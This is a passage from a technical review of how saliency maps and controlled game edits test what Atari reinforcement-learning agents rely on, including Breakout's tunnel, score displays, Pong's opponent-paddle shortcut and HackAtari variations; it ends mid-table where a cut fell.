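The tunnel would be more interesting in a DQN, which chooses actions using its value estimates. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found it with relevance propagation. Across six training runs, relevance built up first on the ball, then on the paddle, and finally on the tunnel area. When a trained agent played a game, relevance at first followed the ball. After the ball hit the third row of bricks, which doubles its speed, the agent sent it towards the leftmost column. Once the tunnel was open, an area above the wall stayed highly relevant, even while the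 ball was below the wall.

Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted this as strategic behaviour. They also noticed that if the agent lost the ball at this stage with its paddle away from the centre, it did not launch a new one, and play resumed only when the agent picked the right action at random.

The maps fit several explanations. The agent might aim at gaps wherever they are, or it might have learned to send fast balls to the left edge, where a gap then appears. The network might also give high values to screens with an opening in the top left. Nikulin and colleagues, quoted in a later survey, suggest that one of their PPO agents may have no notion of a tunnel and just hit the ball wherever it has already managed to hit it. As long as the tunnel is always on the left, all of these explanations predict saliency in the same place.

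### Moving the tunnel

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) trained an A2C agent and moved the tunnel using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the position of every object. In one test they mirrored the brick pattern from left to right, and in another they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. They also slid the bricks sideways in small steps. If the agent had learned to identify tunnels, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel.

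The bright saliency patch in the original frame had no equally bright counterpart in either mirrored frame. Saliency on the tunnel weakened as the bricks moved left and grew as they moved right. The paddle was on the right in that frame, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained the change. Atrey and colleagues moved the ball and paddle to the far left and repeated the test, but the saliency still depended on the tunnel's position. They concluded that the tunnel and its location had been confounded in the original maps.

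This refutes the general claim that saliency on a tunnel means the agent recognises tunnels. It is weaker evidence about what the agent does, because the *Breakout* test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could have learned to aim at a tunnel on the left but not at one on the right, especially if it had rarely seen one there. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that when a hypothesis drawn from a map fails, this kind of test cannot show whether the map misrepresented the network or people misread the map.

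Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention, and the distinction is useful for the rest of the literature. Blurring a patch is a distortion, which changes the pixels but not the game's state and may produce a picture that no game could. Mirroring the whole scene changes the state but keeps the relations between the objects. A third kind, which they call "fat-hand", changes more than the experimenter intended. For instance, teleporting the player away from an enemy also changes which paths and rewards are nearby.

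### Enemy distance and the survey of claims

In *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*, the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues watched saliency maps of their A2C agent and thought that enemies became more salient when they came close to the player, which would make sense if the agent used their positions to avoid them. They measured each of the five enemies' distance from the player and saliency under object masking over 1,000 frames. Two of the enemies showed clear correlations between distance and saliency, but in opposite directions (−0.28 and +0.12). The researchers then moved salient enemies nearer to the player or further away. The resulting correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

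They describe the overall result as no correlation, which is a little too strong. When the saliency maps were made by blurring instead of object masking, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the experimenters moved the enemies, only one still showed a significant effect, which was small. Most of the pattern in ordinary play therefore probably came from something else that tended to change along with distance. In a third test, on *Amidar*'s score display, editing the score changed how well the agent played, but the saliency maps stayed much the same.

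Few researchers had made checks like these. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about Atari agents based on saliency maps. All 46 claims assumed that the agent was focusing on the salient areas, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that a *Seaquest* agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

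The tests researchers did run were simple and informative. Saliency maps suggested that a deep Q-network playing *Ms. Pac-Man* had memorised positions, so the researchers put an extra pellet next to the agent's usual route. The agent went past without eating it. In *Space Invaders*, the same researchers flipped the triangular formation of ships that the agent usually cleared by shooting from the left. The agent kept shooting from the left and failed.

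### Five methods tested on deep Q-networks

Greydanus and colleagues could draw separate saliency maps for the actor and the critic. A Q-network does not have these two parts, and each of its outputs is the sum of a state value and an advantage. Huber and colleagues argue that a map of a single Q-value therefore cannot show whether a region matters because the game is going well or because a particular action is better than the others.

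Saliency formulas can score the same patch very differently. Suppose a network gives two actions the values 5.00 and 4.96, a gap of the size that Wang and colleagues measured in *Seaquest*. Hiding patch A lowers both values by 2, while hiding patch B lowers only the first, by 0.05. The table applies three of the formulas that Huber and colleagues tested. Occlusion scores a patch by the drop in the chosen action's value. Noise Sensitivity, their name for the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, uses half the sum of the squared changes in all the values. SARFA first converts the values to probabilities that sum to 1, which cancels any change common to all actions.

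| Hidden patch | Q-values afterwards | Greedy action | Occlusion | Noise Sensitivity | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 and 2.96 | same | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4.95 and 4.96 | changes | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.025 |

Two of the three maps would highlight patch A and show nothing at patch B, even though only patch B affects what the agent does.

Huber and colleagues trained DQN agents on *Pac-Man*, *Breakout*, *Space Invaders* and *Frostbite* and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game. Two of these were RISE and LIME. RISE covers the frame with thousands of random masks and averages the results. LIME divides the frame into small regions and fits a simple model that predicts the output from which regions are visible.

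The first test, parameter randomisation, replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and redrew the maps each time. A map that hardly changes depends little on what the network learned. Occlusion, RISE and SARFA passed. Noise Sensitivity maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, which is a serious failing because that layer turns features into Q-values. Using black patches instead of blur made no real difference, but measuring only the chosen action's Q-value instead of all of them fixed the problem. LIME scored badly on one of three similarity measures, but probably only because its maps always have edges in the same places.

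The second test was a form of input degradation run in reverse. It starts with a completely covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture, beginning with the most salient. If the map is right, the output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues ran the test once on the Q-value and once on the advantage, which they defined as the Q-value minus the average over all actions. They used black and random pixels as covers. These are the averages for *Pac-Man*, where higher is better and only figures in the same column are comparable:

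| Method | Q-value, black cover | Advantage, black cover | Q-value, random cover | Advantage, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black patches) | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA (black patches) | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (three versions) | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.46 to 0.67 | −0.44 to −0.36 |
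| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With a black cover, Occlusion did best on the Q-value and SARFA did best on the advantage, as their formulas suggest. None of the SARFA maps of *Pac-Man* that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the score display, while maps from the other methods often did. The score is a good clue to how the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

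With a random cover, both methods did worse than a map of random numbers. Occlusion improved when it used grey patches instead of black, scoring 2.98 on the Q-value, but it then did worse than the random map under a black cover. These rankings therefore depend heavily on how the test hides information. Huber and colleagues had tuned each method's settings for this same kind of test, so careless settings don't explain the poor results.

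The results differed again in *Breakout*, where LIME did best on most of the measures and scored 5.8 to 7.5 on the Q-value under a black cover. Noise Sensitivity scored 3.04 and a random map 2.13, and both varied by more than that from state to state. This is a poor result for the blurring method in the game that made it known. It does not directly discredit the tunnel maps of Greydanus and colleagues, because a critic has only one output and the problem of adding up all the actions doesn't arise.

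### Where saliency maps have worked

The best argument for saliency maps comes from cases where researchers already knew what an agent relied on or later checked it. Greydanus and colleagues created such a case by adding a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, in which the brightest pixel indicated the action that a strong expert agent would choose. One group of agents learned to imitate the expert from these frames, and a control group learned from frames with random hints. All of them played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play. But in all three games tested, the saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels for the first group and not for the control group.

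The maps also helped non-experts. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing *Breakout*. The share who said the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them.

This was an easy case, though, because the agents learned by supervised imitation rather than from rewards, and the hint was a small, isolated signal that revealed the correct action. Cues for value are often redundant. Suppose a value estimate is $\min(x_1 + x_2,\,1)$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the score is high and $x_2$ is 1 if few bricks are left. Late in a good game, both cues are 1 and so is the estimate. Hiding either cue leaves the estimate at 1, and the gradient for both is zero because their sum is above 1. Jacobian and single-patch maps would show neither cue, even though the estimate depends only on those two.

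Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a less artificial success for heatmaps in *Video Pinball*. The heatmaps of a DQN agent gave almost no relevance to the flippers, and the researchers confirmed by watching the games that the agent was not using them. Instead, it nudged the table so that the ball passed back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely.

The most relevant recent evaluation for Q-learning is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025). It compares DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a distribution of returns, with the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO, using ten agents of each kind. Beylier and colleagues added up the relevance over whole objects in a fixed set of frames, so changes during training could only come from the network's weights. By the end of training on *Breakout*, the bricks received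 about 60% of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN and about 20% in A2C and PPO. Three other saliency methods showed the same difference.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the bricks' colour. The Q-learning agents' scores collapsed, in the worst cases to almost nothing, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Changing the score display and the wall above it, which had received little relevance, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Here the maps correctly predicted behaviour. The researchers attribute the difference between the Q-learning agents and the others partly to the replay buffer, which A2C and PPO don't have.

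This also weakens the case for applying Atrey and colleagues' tunnel result to DQN. Their agent was trained with A2C, and A2C agents seem to depend far less on the bricks than DQN agents do. A Q-network might respond more consistently to a moved tunnel, or it might fail completely. Recolouring all the bricks doesn't show which would happen, because it tests whether the agent needs the bricks to look familiar, not whether it uses the gap between them.

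Some researchers compare maps with human eye movements instead. Nikulin and colleagues did this for their attention maps, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a study in which agents' maps became more like human gaze during training. This resemblance can make a map more believable, but a network may use the same region as a person for a different purpose, or use a region that people ignore.

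### A test that would settle the tunnel question

A saliency map can show that a network's output in a given frame is sensitive to a certain kind of change in a certain region. This can suggest what to test and occasionally reveal something nobody had thought of, such as the unused flippers. The map cannot show which property of the region matters, whether the agent would act differently without it, or whether the agent is pursuing a goal.

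The missing experiment on the tunnel is to edit the game's state while a trained DQN is playing. The experimenter would open a gap in different columns of the wall, remove the same number of bricks elsewhere as a control, and keep the ball's approach to the paddle the same. The Q-values would show whether the gap changed the greedy action or only the state value. To show that the agent aims at tunnels, the experimenter would have to let the game continue and find that the ball went to each column tested more often when it had a gap than when its bricks were in place. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel but recorded only saliency, and Beylier and colleagues recorded scores but did not move the tunnel.

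Even a good experiment on one agent wouldn't show which saliency method to trust in general. Testing the methods on a complicated system whose workings are completely known would help. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built such a system in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* by writing two emulators of the console. Both exactly reproduce the reference emulator's memory and screen on all 64 games tested, and they also supply gradients from the picture back to the memory, the program and the joystick. Since every step from joystick to screen is known, anyone can check whether an explanation method has identified the right cause.

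Maier and colleagues demonstrate this with *Space Invaders*, where the joystick moves the player's cannon. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and an infinitesimal push doesn't change it. A naive gradient map would therefore wrongly indicate that the joystick does nothing. When they replaced the jump between positions with a smooth approximation, all the gradient for "right" fell on the cannon.

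So far this is a proof of concept. Maier and colleagues have not ranked any saliency methods or examined a trained agent. They also know only the game's mechanism. A Q-network connected to the game would still turn the screen into actions through weights that nobody has deciphered. Researchers could therefore use the emulator to check an explanation of what put the tunnel on the screen, but not of what the network does with it.

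## Score displays in Enduro, Breakout, Amidar and Sonic

A score display is easier to test than the tunnel in *Breakout*. An experimenter can overwrite the digits on the screen without changing the ball, the enemies or the rewards, but has to edit the game itself to move the tunnel. If the agent plays differently after the digits change, its choices depended on the display. Saliency maps had suggested in several games that value networks use the score, but few researchers went on to change the display.

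### Where the score appears in saliency maps

Wang and colleagues made separate Jacobian maps for the two streams of a dueling network trained with Double DQN on the racing game *Enduro*. The value stream was sensitive to the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream was sensitive to the nearest car when one was directly in front, and to very little when the road ahead was clear. They illustrate this with only two moments of play, but the pattern would fit a network that used the score to estimate how much reward was coming and not to decide which way to steer.

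Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, found that the score showed up in Jacobian maps of ordinary DQN agents in several games. They concluded that DQN bases its value estimates partly on the score pixels, and suggested training an agent that doesn't receive them. The maps don't fully support that conclusion, because a gradient measures only the effect of slight changes in brightness, not the effect of a 3 turning into an 8.

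A third example comes from the actor-critic agents in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019). The paper used IMPALA, which trains one actor-critic network on games played by many copies of the agent in parallel. An attention layer limited what the rest of the network received from each frame. In most games, this layer gave high weights to the player, enemies, power-ups and the score.

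They also blurred patches of a *Ms. Pac-Man* frame, as Greydanus and colleagues had done, and compared this agent with a feedforward agent without an attention layer. In the feedforward agent, the policy depended mostly on the area around Ms. Pac-Man, while the critic's estimate depended mostly on the score. In the attention agent, the critic's estimate instead depended on the paths ahead in the maze.

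So two critics trained on the same game and the same rewards learned to rely on different cues. This may be because the attention agent had a memory and received its previous reward as an input, which would let it track its points without reading them off the screen. The feedforward agent had neither. Mott and colleagues did not test this explanation.

To check that their attention maps were not misleading, they removed every location with less than a tenth of the highest attention weight. The agent's performance on four games did not get worse, so the heavily weighted regions are enough to maintain its performance. This doesn't show that the agent needs all of those regions, and it might play as well without the score.

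### Enduro's countdown

In *Enduro*, the player has to overtake a certain number of cars each day, and a panel at the bottom of the screen shows how many are left. Once the count reaches zero, overtaking brings no more reward until the next day. The "score" in Wang and colleagues' maps is probably this panel.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, studied the same panel using Rainbow, a Q-learning agent. They added a module that produces two separate sets of importance ratings for the locations in a 7-by-7 grid. They call the top-rated location in each set a "gaze". For most of the race, one gaze stayed on the player's car and the other on cars further up the road. When 13 cars were left to overtake, the second gaze moved from the road to the countdown.

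Discounting may explain why this happened so late. Suppose the agent overtakes a car every 10 decisions, and the wait for the next day is long enough to ignore. With $n$ cars left, the state is worth

$$V_n = \gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \dots + \gamma^{10n}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 9.5 for both 200 and 100 cars, with a difference of less than 0.001. It is 6.9 for 13 cars, 2.5 for 3 cars and 0 once the target is met. Using the number would barely improve a network's estimates early in the day, but leaving it out would cause large errors near the end. The overtaking rate is invented, and a different one would change when the countdown starts to matter.

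When the countdown reached zero, a set of flags replaced it. Both gazes moved to the flags, and the agent stopped driving. The agent accelerated again shortly before the next day began, while the flags were still up. At that point one gaze was on the sky and mountains, which have distinctive colours at dawn.

Yang and colleagues say the agent stops because it recognises the flags as a sign of zero return. But if the return were zero whatever the agent did, every action would have the same value, which would not explain why the agent does nothing rather than steer left. Very small differences between the network's value estimates could have determined the action. The early acceleration also suggests that the next day's rewards still affected those estimates at that point.

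Yang and colleagues did not edit the display. Painting the flags over the countdown mid-race would show whether the flags make the agent stop, and painting in a false "3" would show whether the countdown changes only the state value. The gazes are also coarse. Based on the network's dimensions, each grid location covers a square 36 pixels wide in an image 84 pixels wide, so a gaze at the panel also includes much of what surrounds it. They acknowledge that their method can't pick out individual objects.

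### Breakout's two walls

*Breakout* has only two walls of bricks. They are identical, and the second appears when the player has cleared the first. When the same bricks are missing and the ball is in the same place, a DQN agent can tell which wall it is playing only from the score, because its four-frame input holds no other record of earlier play.

Suppose that one brick is left, that the agent hits a brick every 20 decisions and never loses the ball, and that each brick brings a clipped reward of 1. On the first wall, more bricks follow, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the state is worth

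$$\gamma^{20} + \gamma^{40} + \gamma^{60} + \dots \approx \frac{\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma^{20}} = \frac{0.818}{0.182} \approx 4.5$$

The true sum ends with the second wall, but by then the terms are too small to matter. On the second wall, the state is worth only $\gamma^{20}$, or about 0.8. An accurate value network has to use the score here. The higher score goes with the lower value because the score counts past rewards and the return counts future ones. A network can therefore rely heavily on the score without assigning high values to high scores.

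The score can change which action is best. Suppose that losing a life ends the episode, as in DQN's training, and that the agent can play either a fast shot that hits the last brick after 20 decisions but then loses the ball, or a slow shot that hits it after 40 and keeps the ball in play.

| Shot | Value on the first wall | Value on the second wall |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, then loses the ball | 0.82 | 0.82 |
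| Slow, keeps the ball | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| Greedy action | slow | fast |

An agent that couldn't see the score would have to give both situations the same value estimate. If nine in ten of the one-brick screens in its replay buffer came from the first wall, the estimate with the smallest squared error for the original state would be 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 4.1. That is slightly below the correct value for the first wall, 4.5, and about five times the correct value for the second, 0.8.

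Zahavy and colleagues worried, conversely, that a network that depends too much on the digits might fail to apply what it learned on the first wall to the second, because an agent that has rarely finished the first wall has rarely seen a high score. They noted that the best agents of the time scored around 450. They gave the maximum as 896, or 448 per wall, but those figures are for the arcade machine. The Atari 2600 version has six rows of 18 bricks, worth 432 points per wall and 864 in all, so an agent at 450 has only just started on the second wall.

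Their own observations suggest another explanation for the low scores. When few bricks were left, their DQN agent often got stuck, with the ball following a fixed path that hit no bricks. This could keep an agent near the end of the first wall even if it ignored the score. Some other agents got past the first wall. In the comparison that Yang and colleagues give, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns averages 612.5 points, well into the second wall. The feedforward actor-critic agent of Mott and colleagues scored higher, at roughly 850 points if one converts its score using the usual human and random baselines.

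When Beylier and colleagues changed *Breakout*'s score display, their DQN agents played as before, so either the display affected only the state value or the networks hardly used it. Testing whether a Q-network distinguishes the first wall from the second would require showing it a nearly empty second wall with a first-wall score and checking whether its estimates rise.

### Amidar's score as a clock

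In both *Enduro* and *Breakout*, the display gives information about future rewards that the rest of the screen lacks. A score can also be useful in training as a clock, because an Atari game without added randomness always responds the same way to the same series of actions.

Suppose the player in a maze game passes the same junction three times, with 40, 90 and 150 points on the display, and the safe turns are left, right and left. An agent could learn the three turns from the digits without learning to watch for enemies. If someone changed the display to 90 during the first visit, the agent would turn right and might run into an enemy. A saliency map could highlight the score as brightly for this agent as it does in *Breakout*, where reading the score helps an agent play well.

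Atrey and colleagues investigated this possibility in *Amidar*. Their A2C agent's saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. They considered whether the agent had learned that a rising score goes with higher reward, or had memorised which action goes with which score. They altered the display in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples.

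The agent earned less reward than usual when the score display was altered, mostly because it died earlier. The loss varied in size, and the paper links poor performance particularly to the two changes that put the numbers out of order. Saliency on the display, however, changed over time almost as it did in the unaltered game. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency for three kinds of saliency map. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.01.

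| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blurring | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274* | −0.10* | not reported |
| New random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142* | −0.02 | 0.281* |
| One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286* |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119* | −0.09* | 0.261* |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the object-masking correlations are significant. According to the text, they range from 0.041 to 0.274 and all but one are insignificant, but in the results table all but one are significant. The table is probably right, since its p-values are what correlations of these sizes would give with 1,000 data points.

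Either way, saliency is only weakly related to performance, since even a correlation of 0.286 accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Successive steps of a game are not independent, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. Some of the correlation may also come from the method. After a death, Atrey and colleagues kept the reward at its last value and set the saliency to zero, so an early death changed both at once.

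The fall in reward is the more important evidence about what agents use, because the display must have affected the actor's policy as well as the critic's estimate. In the maps from *Enduro* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, by contrast, the score seemed to matter mainly for state value.

This doesn't show that the agent had memorised actions by score. An agent that looked up its actions by score should do about as badly with a frozen number as with a random one, since both would give it the wrong entry most of the time, but the frozen number seems to have done less harm. Sudden jumps may have disrupted the agent because they were unfamiliar. In ordinary play, the score never falls from 150 to 0 between one frame and the next, and such a change might disrupt even a network that didn't use the score.

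### The scoreboard in Sonic

*Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game in which the player runs and jumps through long levels, provides the clearest evidence that a display can be enough to train on. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used a benchmark with 47 training levels and 11 unseen test levels. Agents earned reward for moving further right, not for the points on the display. The paper doesn't name the training algorithm for this experiment, but its later experiments on simulated control tasks used PPO, so an actor-critic method is likely, and nothing suggests Q-learning.

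In Sonic, saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner. Song and colleagues then trained an agent whose only input was the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the reward at which they stopped training the ordinary agent. Its input did not include Sonic, the ground or any obstacle, so it must have learned when to press which button. This only works because the levels play out the same way each time.

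The result shows what the scoreboard makes possible, but an agent that sees the whole screen might still ignore the scoreboard. A second experiment tested this by covering only the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. It used both NatureCNN, which has the same kind of convolutional layers as DQN, and the deeper network introduced with IMPALA.

| Network | Test reward with scoreboard | Test reward without scoreboard | Gain |
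|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 11% |

The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are about two and three times that. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so it's hard to say how certain the gains are. Removing the scoreboard closed only 2 to 3% of the gap between training and test reward, although some of that gap may come from the test levels being harder. Memorising by the scoreboard was one cause of poor generalisation, but clearly not the main one.

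A simple linear model shows why an agent may learn to use both the obstacles and the timer, even if seeing the obstacles is enough. Let $x_1$ be a cue from the obstacles and $x_2$ a cue from the timer display, and suppose that both always equal the correct output in training. The prediction $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is then perfect whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step, and each ends at one half. If the display cue is zero in a new level, the prediction falls to half the correct output.

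Song and colleagues prove a related result for a one-step control problem with a linear policy. When training uses a single level, gradient descent doesn't remove the policy's dependence on features specific to that level. The proof doesn't cover deep Q-networks, which aren't linear, but similar reasoning may still apply. Training reduces prediction error, and as long as two cues always agree, dropping one of them doesn't reduce that error.

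### Why some studies black out the score

Researchers have a more immediate reason to hide the score display when they want an agent to learn what the reward is. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of clips less than two seconds long, and a network learned to predict reward from their choices. An A2C agent trained on the predicted reward instead of the game's own reward. In some experiments, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons.

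The researchers covered the score area with black in all seven Atari games because they wanted the reward network to infer reward from events in the game. If the score had been visible, the network could have learned to infer reward from it instead, since a stack of frames in which the number goes from 120 to 130 shows that the player has just scored. They also covered the count of enemy ships in *Beam Rider* and the speedometer in *Enduro*. They did not tell the agent when it lost a life or when an episode ended, since that is also information about the task.

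The policy received the same kind of 84-by-84 images as the reward network, so these experiments show that actor-critic agents can learn without score pixels. The study does not compare agents with and without the score, so it doesn't measure what the score would have added.

It is harder to find a Q-learning agent that was deliberately trained without a score display. One possible example is in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018). They trained DQN-based agents on learned rewards in nine games, and one of their baselines repeats the 2017 set-up with a DQN-based agent instead of an actor-critic one. If they also kept the black rectangles, their agents had no score display, but their account of the method doesn't mention masking.

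None of the studies discussed here trains the same Q-learning agent with and without the score and compares the results, as Zahavy and colleagues had asked for. The 2013 DQN's crop happened to remove the score in some games, but the 2015 version also added a target network, so comparing the two can't establish the effect of the display.

None of them includes a game in which an action changes the display without changing the reward, either. An experimenter could build such a test from *Breakout*, where the "fire" button does nothing while the ball is in play. During that time, pressing the button would add 432 points to the display and have no other effect. An already trained agent would have no experience of this effect, so its first few presses would reveal little.

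Continued training would be more informative. Near the end of the first wall, pressing the button would make the screen look like the second wall, which is worth 0.8 instead of 4.5, so a Q-network that had learned to tell the walls apart should at first learn to avoid the button. In a game where high scores had gone with high returns, it should at first learn to press it. Either tendency should fade as the network learns that the altered display no longer predicts what follows. If an agent kept pressing the button long after that, even when this reduced its reward, we would have good reason to say that it pursued the score itself.

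## Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

A score display mainly helps a network estimate future reward. The opponent's paddle in *Pong* can also indicate which way to move, so a network that relies on it may choose the wrong action when the paddle is no longer a reliable cue.

In Pong, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The computer moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the computer's paddle, recorded every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames.

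That is accurate enough to play by. The field is 156 pixels high, so if the ball's height were spread evenly over it, the standard deviation would be about 45 pixels. Predicting the ball's height from the opponent's would leave a typical error of

$$45 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.996^2} \approx 4 \text{ pixels}$$

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent could return most balls by following the opponent's paddle, without using the ball's position. Winning a point takes more precision, because the shots that beat the opponent come from the outer 3 pixels at either end of the agent's paddle. The correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball may also be lower in a good agent's games than in a random agent's, because the opponent more often fails to keep up with the good agent's steep shots.

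*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the possibility of such a shortcut. It compared two opponents in a custom version of *Pong*. One followed the ball constantly, as in the Atari game, and the other followed it only when it was coming towards them. Agents trained against the first opponent seemed to learn a much better policy. The paper suggested that these agents used the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position, and considered them unsuitable for playing against people. Its network learned from batches of ten complete games, which is typical of methods that train a policy directly and not of Q-learning.

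### Hiding and freezing the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues came across the shortcut while building agents whose decisions people could read. These agents receive a list of objects, with their positions, speeds and distances from each other, instead of pixels. The agents are trained with PPO, and a program then converts the learned policy into a decision tree. In the *Pong* frame they examined, the tree's action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

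They then checked whether ordinary image-based agents, trained with PPO and using the same kind of convolutional network as DQN, did the same. In one modified game, the opponent was invisible but played as usual. In another, it stood still after returning the ball until the agent hit it back. With the opponent invisible, both the image-based and the tree-based agents fell to about the level of random play. Delfosse and colleagues report similar drops for DQN agents, including one that easily beat the opponent in the normal game but couldn't return the ball once the opponent was invisible.

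Saliency maps for both PPO and DQN highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play. Greydanus and colleagues found little saliency in their A3C agent's map except on the agent's own paddle, and concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability. Neither map could have shown that an agent was using one object's height as a proxy for another's.

For the tree-based agents, the remedy was to remove the opponent from the list of objects before training. These agents scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for agents that had the full list, which shows that an agent can win at *Pong* without knowing where its opponent is. They also played well with the opponent invisible, but that result is less informative because it was inevitable for agents that had never received the opponent's position.

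### Masking everything except the objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tried a less selective remedy, OCCAM, which blanks out the background but keeps all the objects, including the opponent. They trained PPO agents on four versions of it. Object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks turn each object into a white box, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate image. For comparison, they also trained PPO agents on DQN's usual grey frames and on a list of object properties. All the agents scored the maximum of 21 in normal *Pong*.

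| Input | Normal game | Opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN-style grey frames | 21 | −4.38 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.88 |

The agents with object masks apparently didn't use the shortcut, even though the opponent was still on the screen. Blüml and colleagues attribute this partly to the convolutional network's reliance on local patterns. The ball bounces off the agent's paddle, so such a network should link the paddle to the ball more easily than to an opponent on the far side of the screen. Nearness isn't built into a list of properties, and the agent that received such a list did worst.

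This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with grey frames also had a convolutional network. *Pong*'s background is almost a single colour, so it isn't obvious why masking made such a difference.

In the last two columns of the table, agents with binary masks, class masks or planes lost nothing when the opponent disappeared, but lost about 9 to 13 points when it stood still. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account of the shortcut, because agents that needed the opponent to locate the ball should also have lost points when the opponent was hidden. The agents may have used the opponent when it was visible and the ball when it wasn't. Or a still opponent may have led to rallies unlike those in training, in which case the lost points have little to do with using the opponent as a proxy for the ball.

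### HackAtari and its human players

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling had already tested DQN on different built-in modes of the same Atari games in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), and found that it adapted poorly to modes it hadn't trained on. But when the new mode is also more complicated, an agent may do badly simply because the game is harder.

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach and made many of the games easier. The games' source code isn't public, so their software edits the console's memory while the game is running. *Pong* stores the opponent's height in two memory cells, 21 and 50, but only changing cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step. To freeze the opponent, the software checks whether the ball is moving towards the agent and, if so, keeps writing the opponent's old height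 back into memory.

By 2025, HackAtari had more than 224 variations of 33 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used it to test agents trained only on the normal games, for 200 million frames each. They used 17 games and 32 variations. (The text also gives the number of variations as 30, but the paper's own list has 32.)

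To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited people online and assigned each person one of 15 games. The players practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal game and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Of the 160 people who completed the study, 128 remained in the analysis after exclusions, though the main text gives 134 at one point without explaining the difference. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in *Bank Heist* and clearly lower in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the change was a new maze.

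The table shows scores before and after the change in four games. DQN, C51 and i-DQN are Q-learning agents. C51 predicts a distribution of returns, and i-DQN learns a chain of Q-functions, each of which provides the training target for the next. The agents' scores are averages over the middle half of their results, which limits the influence of outliers.

| Game and change | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
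|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
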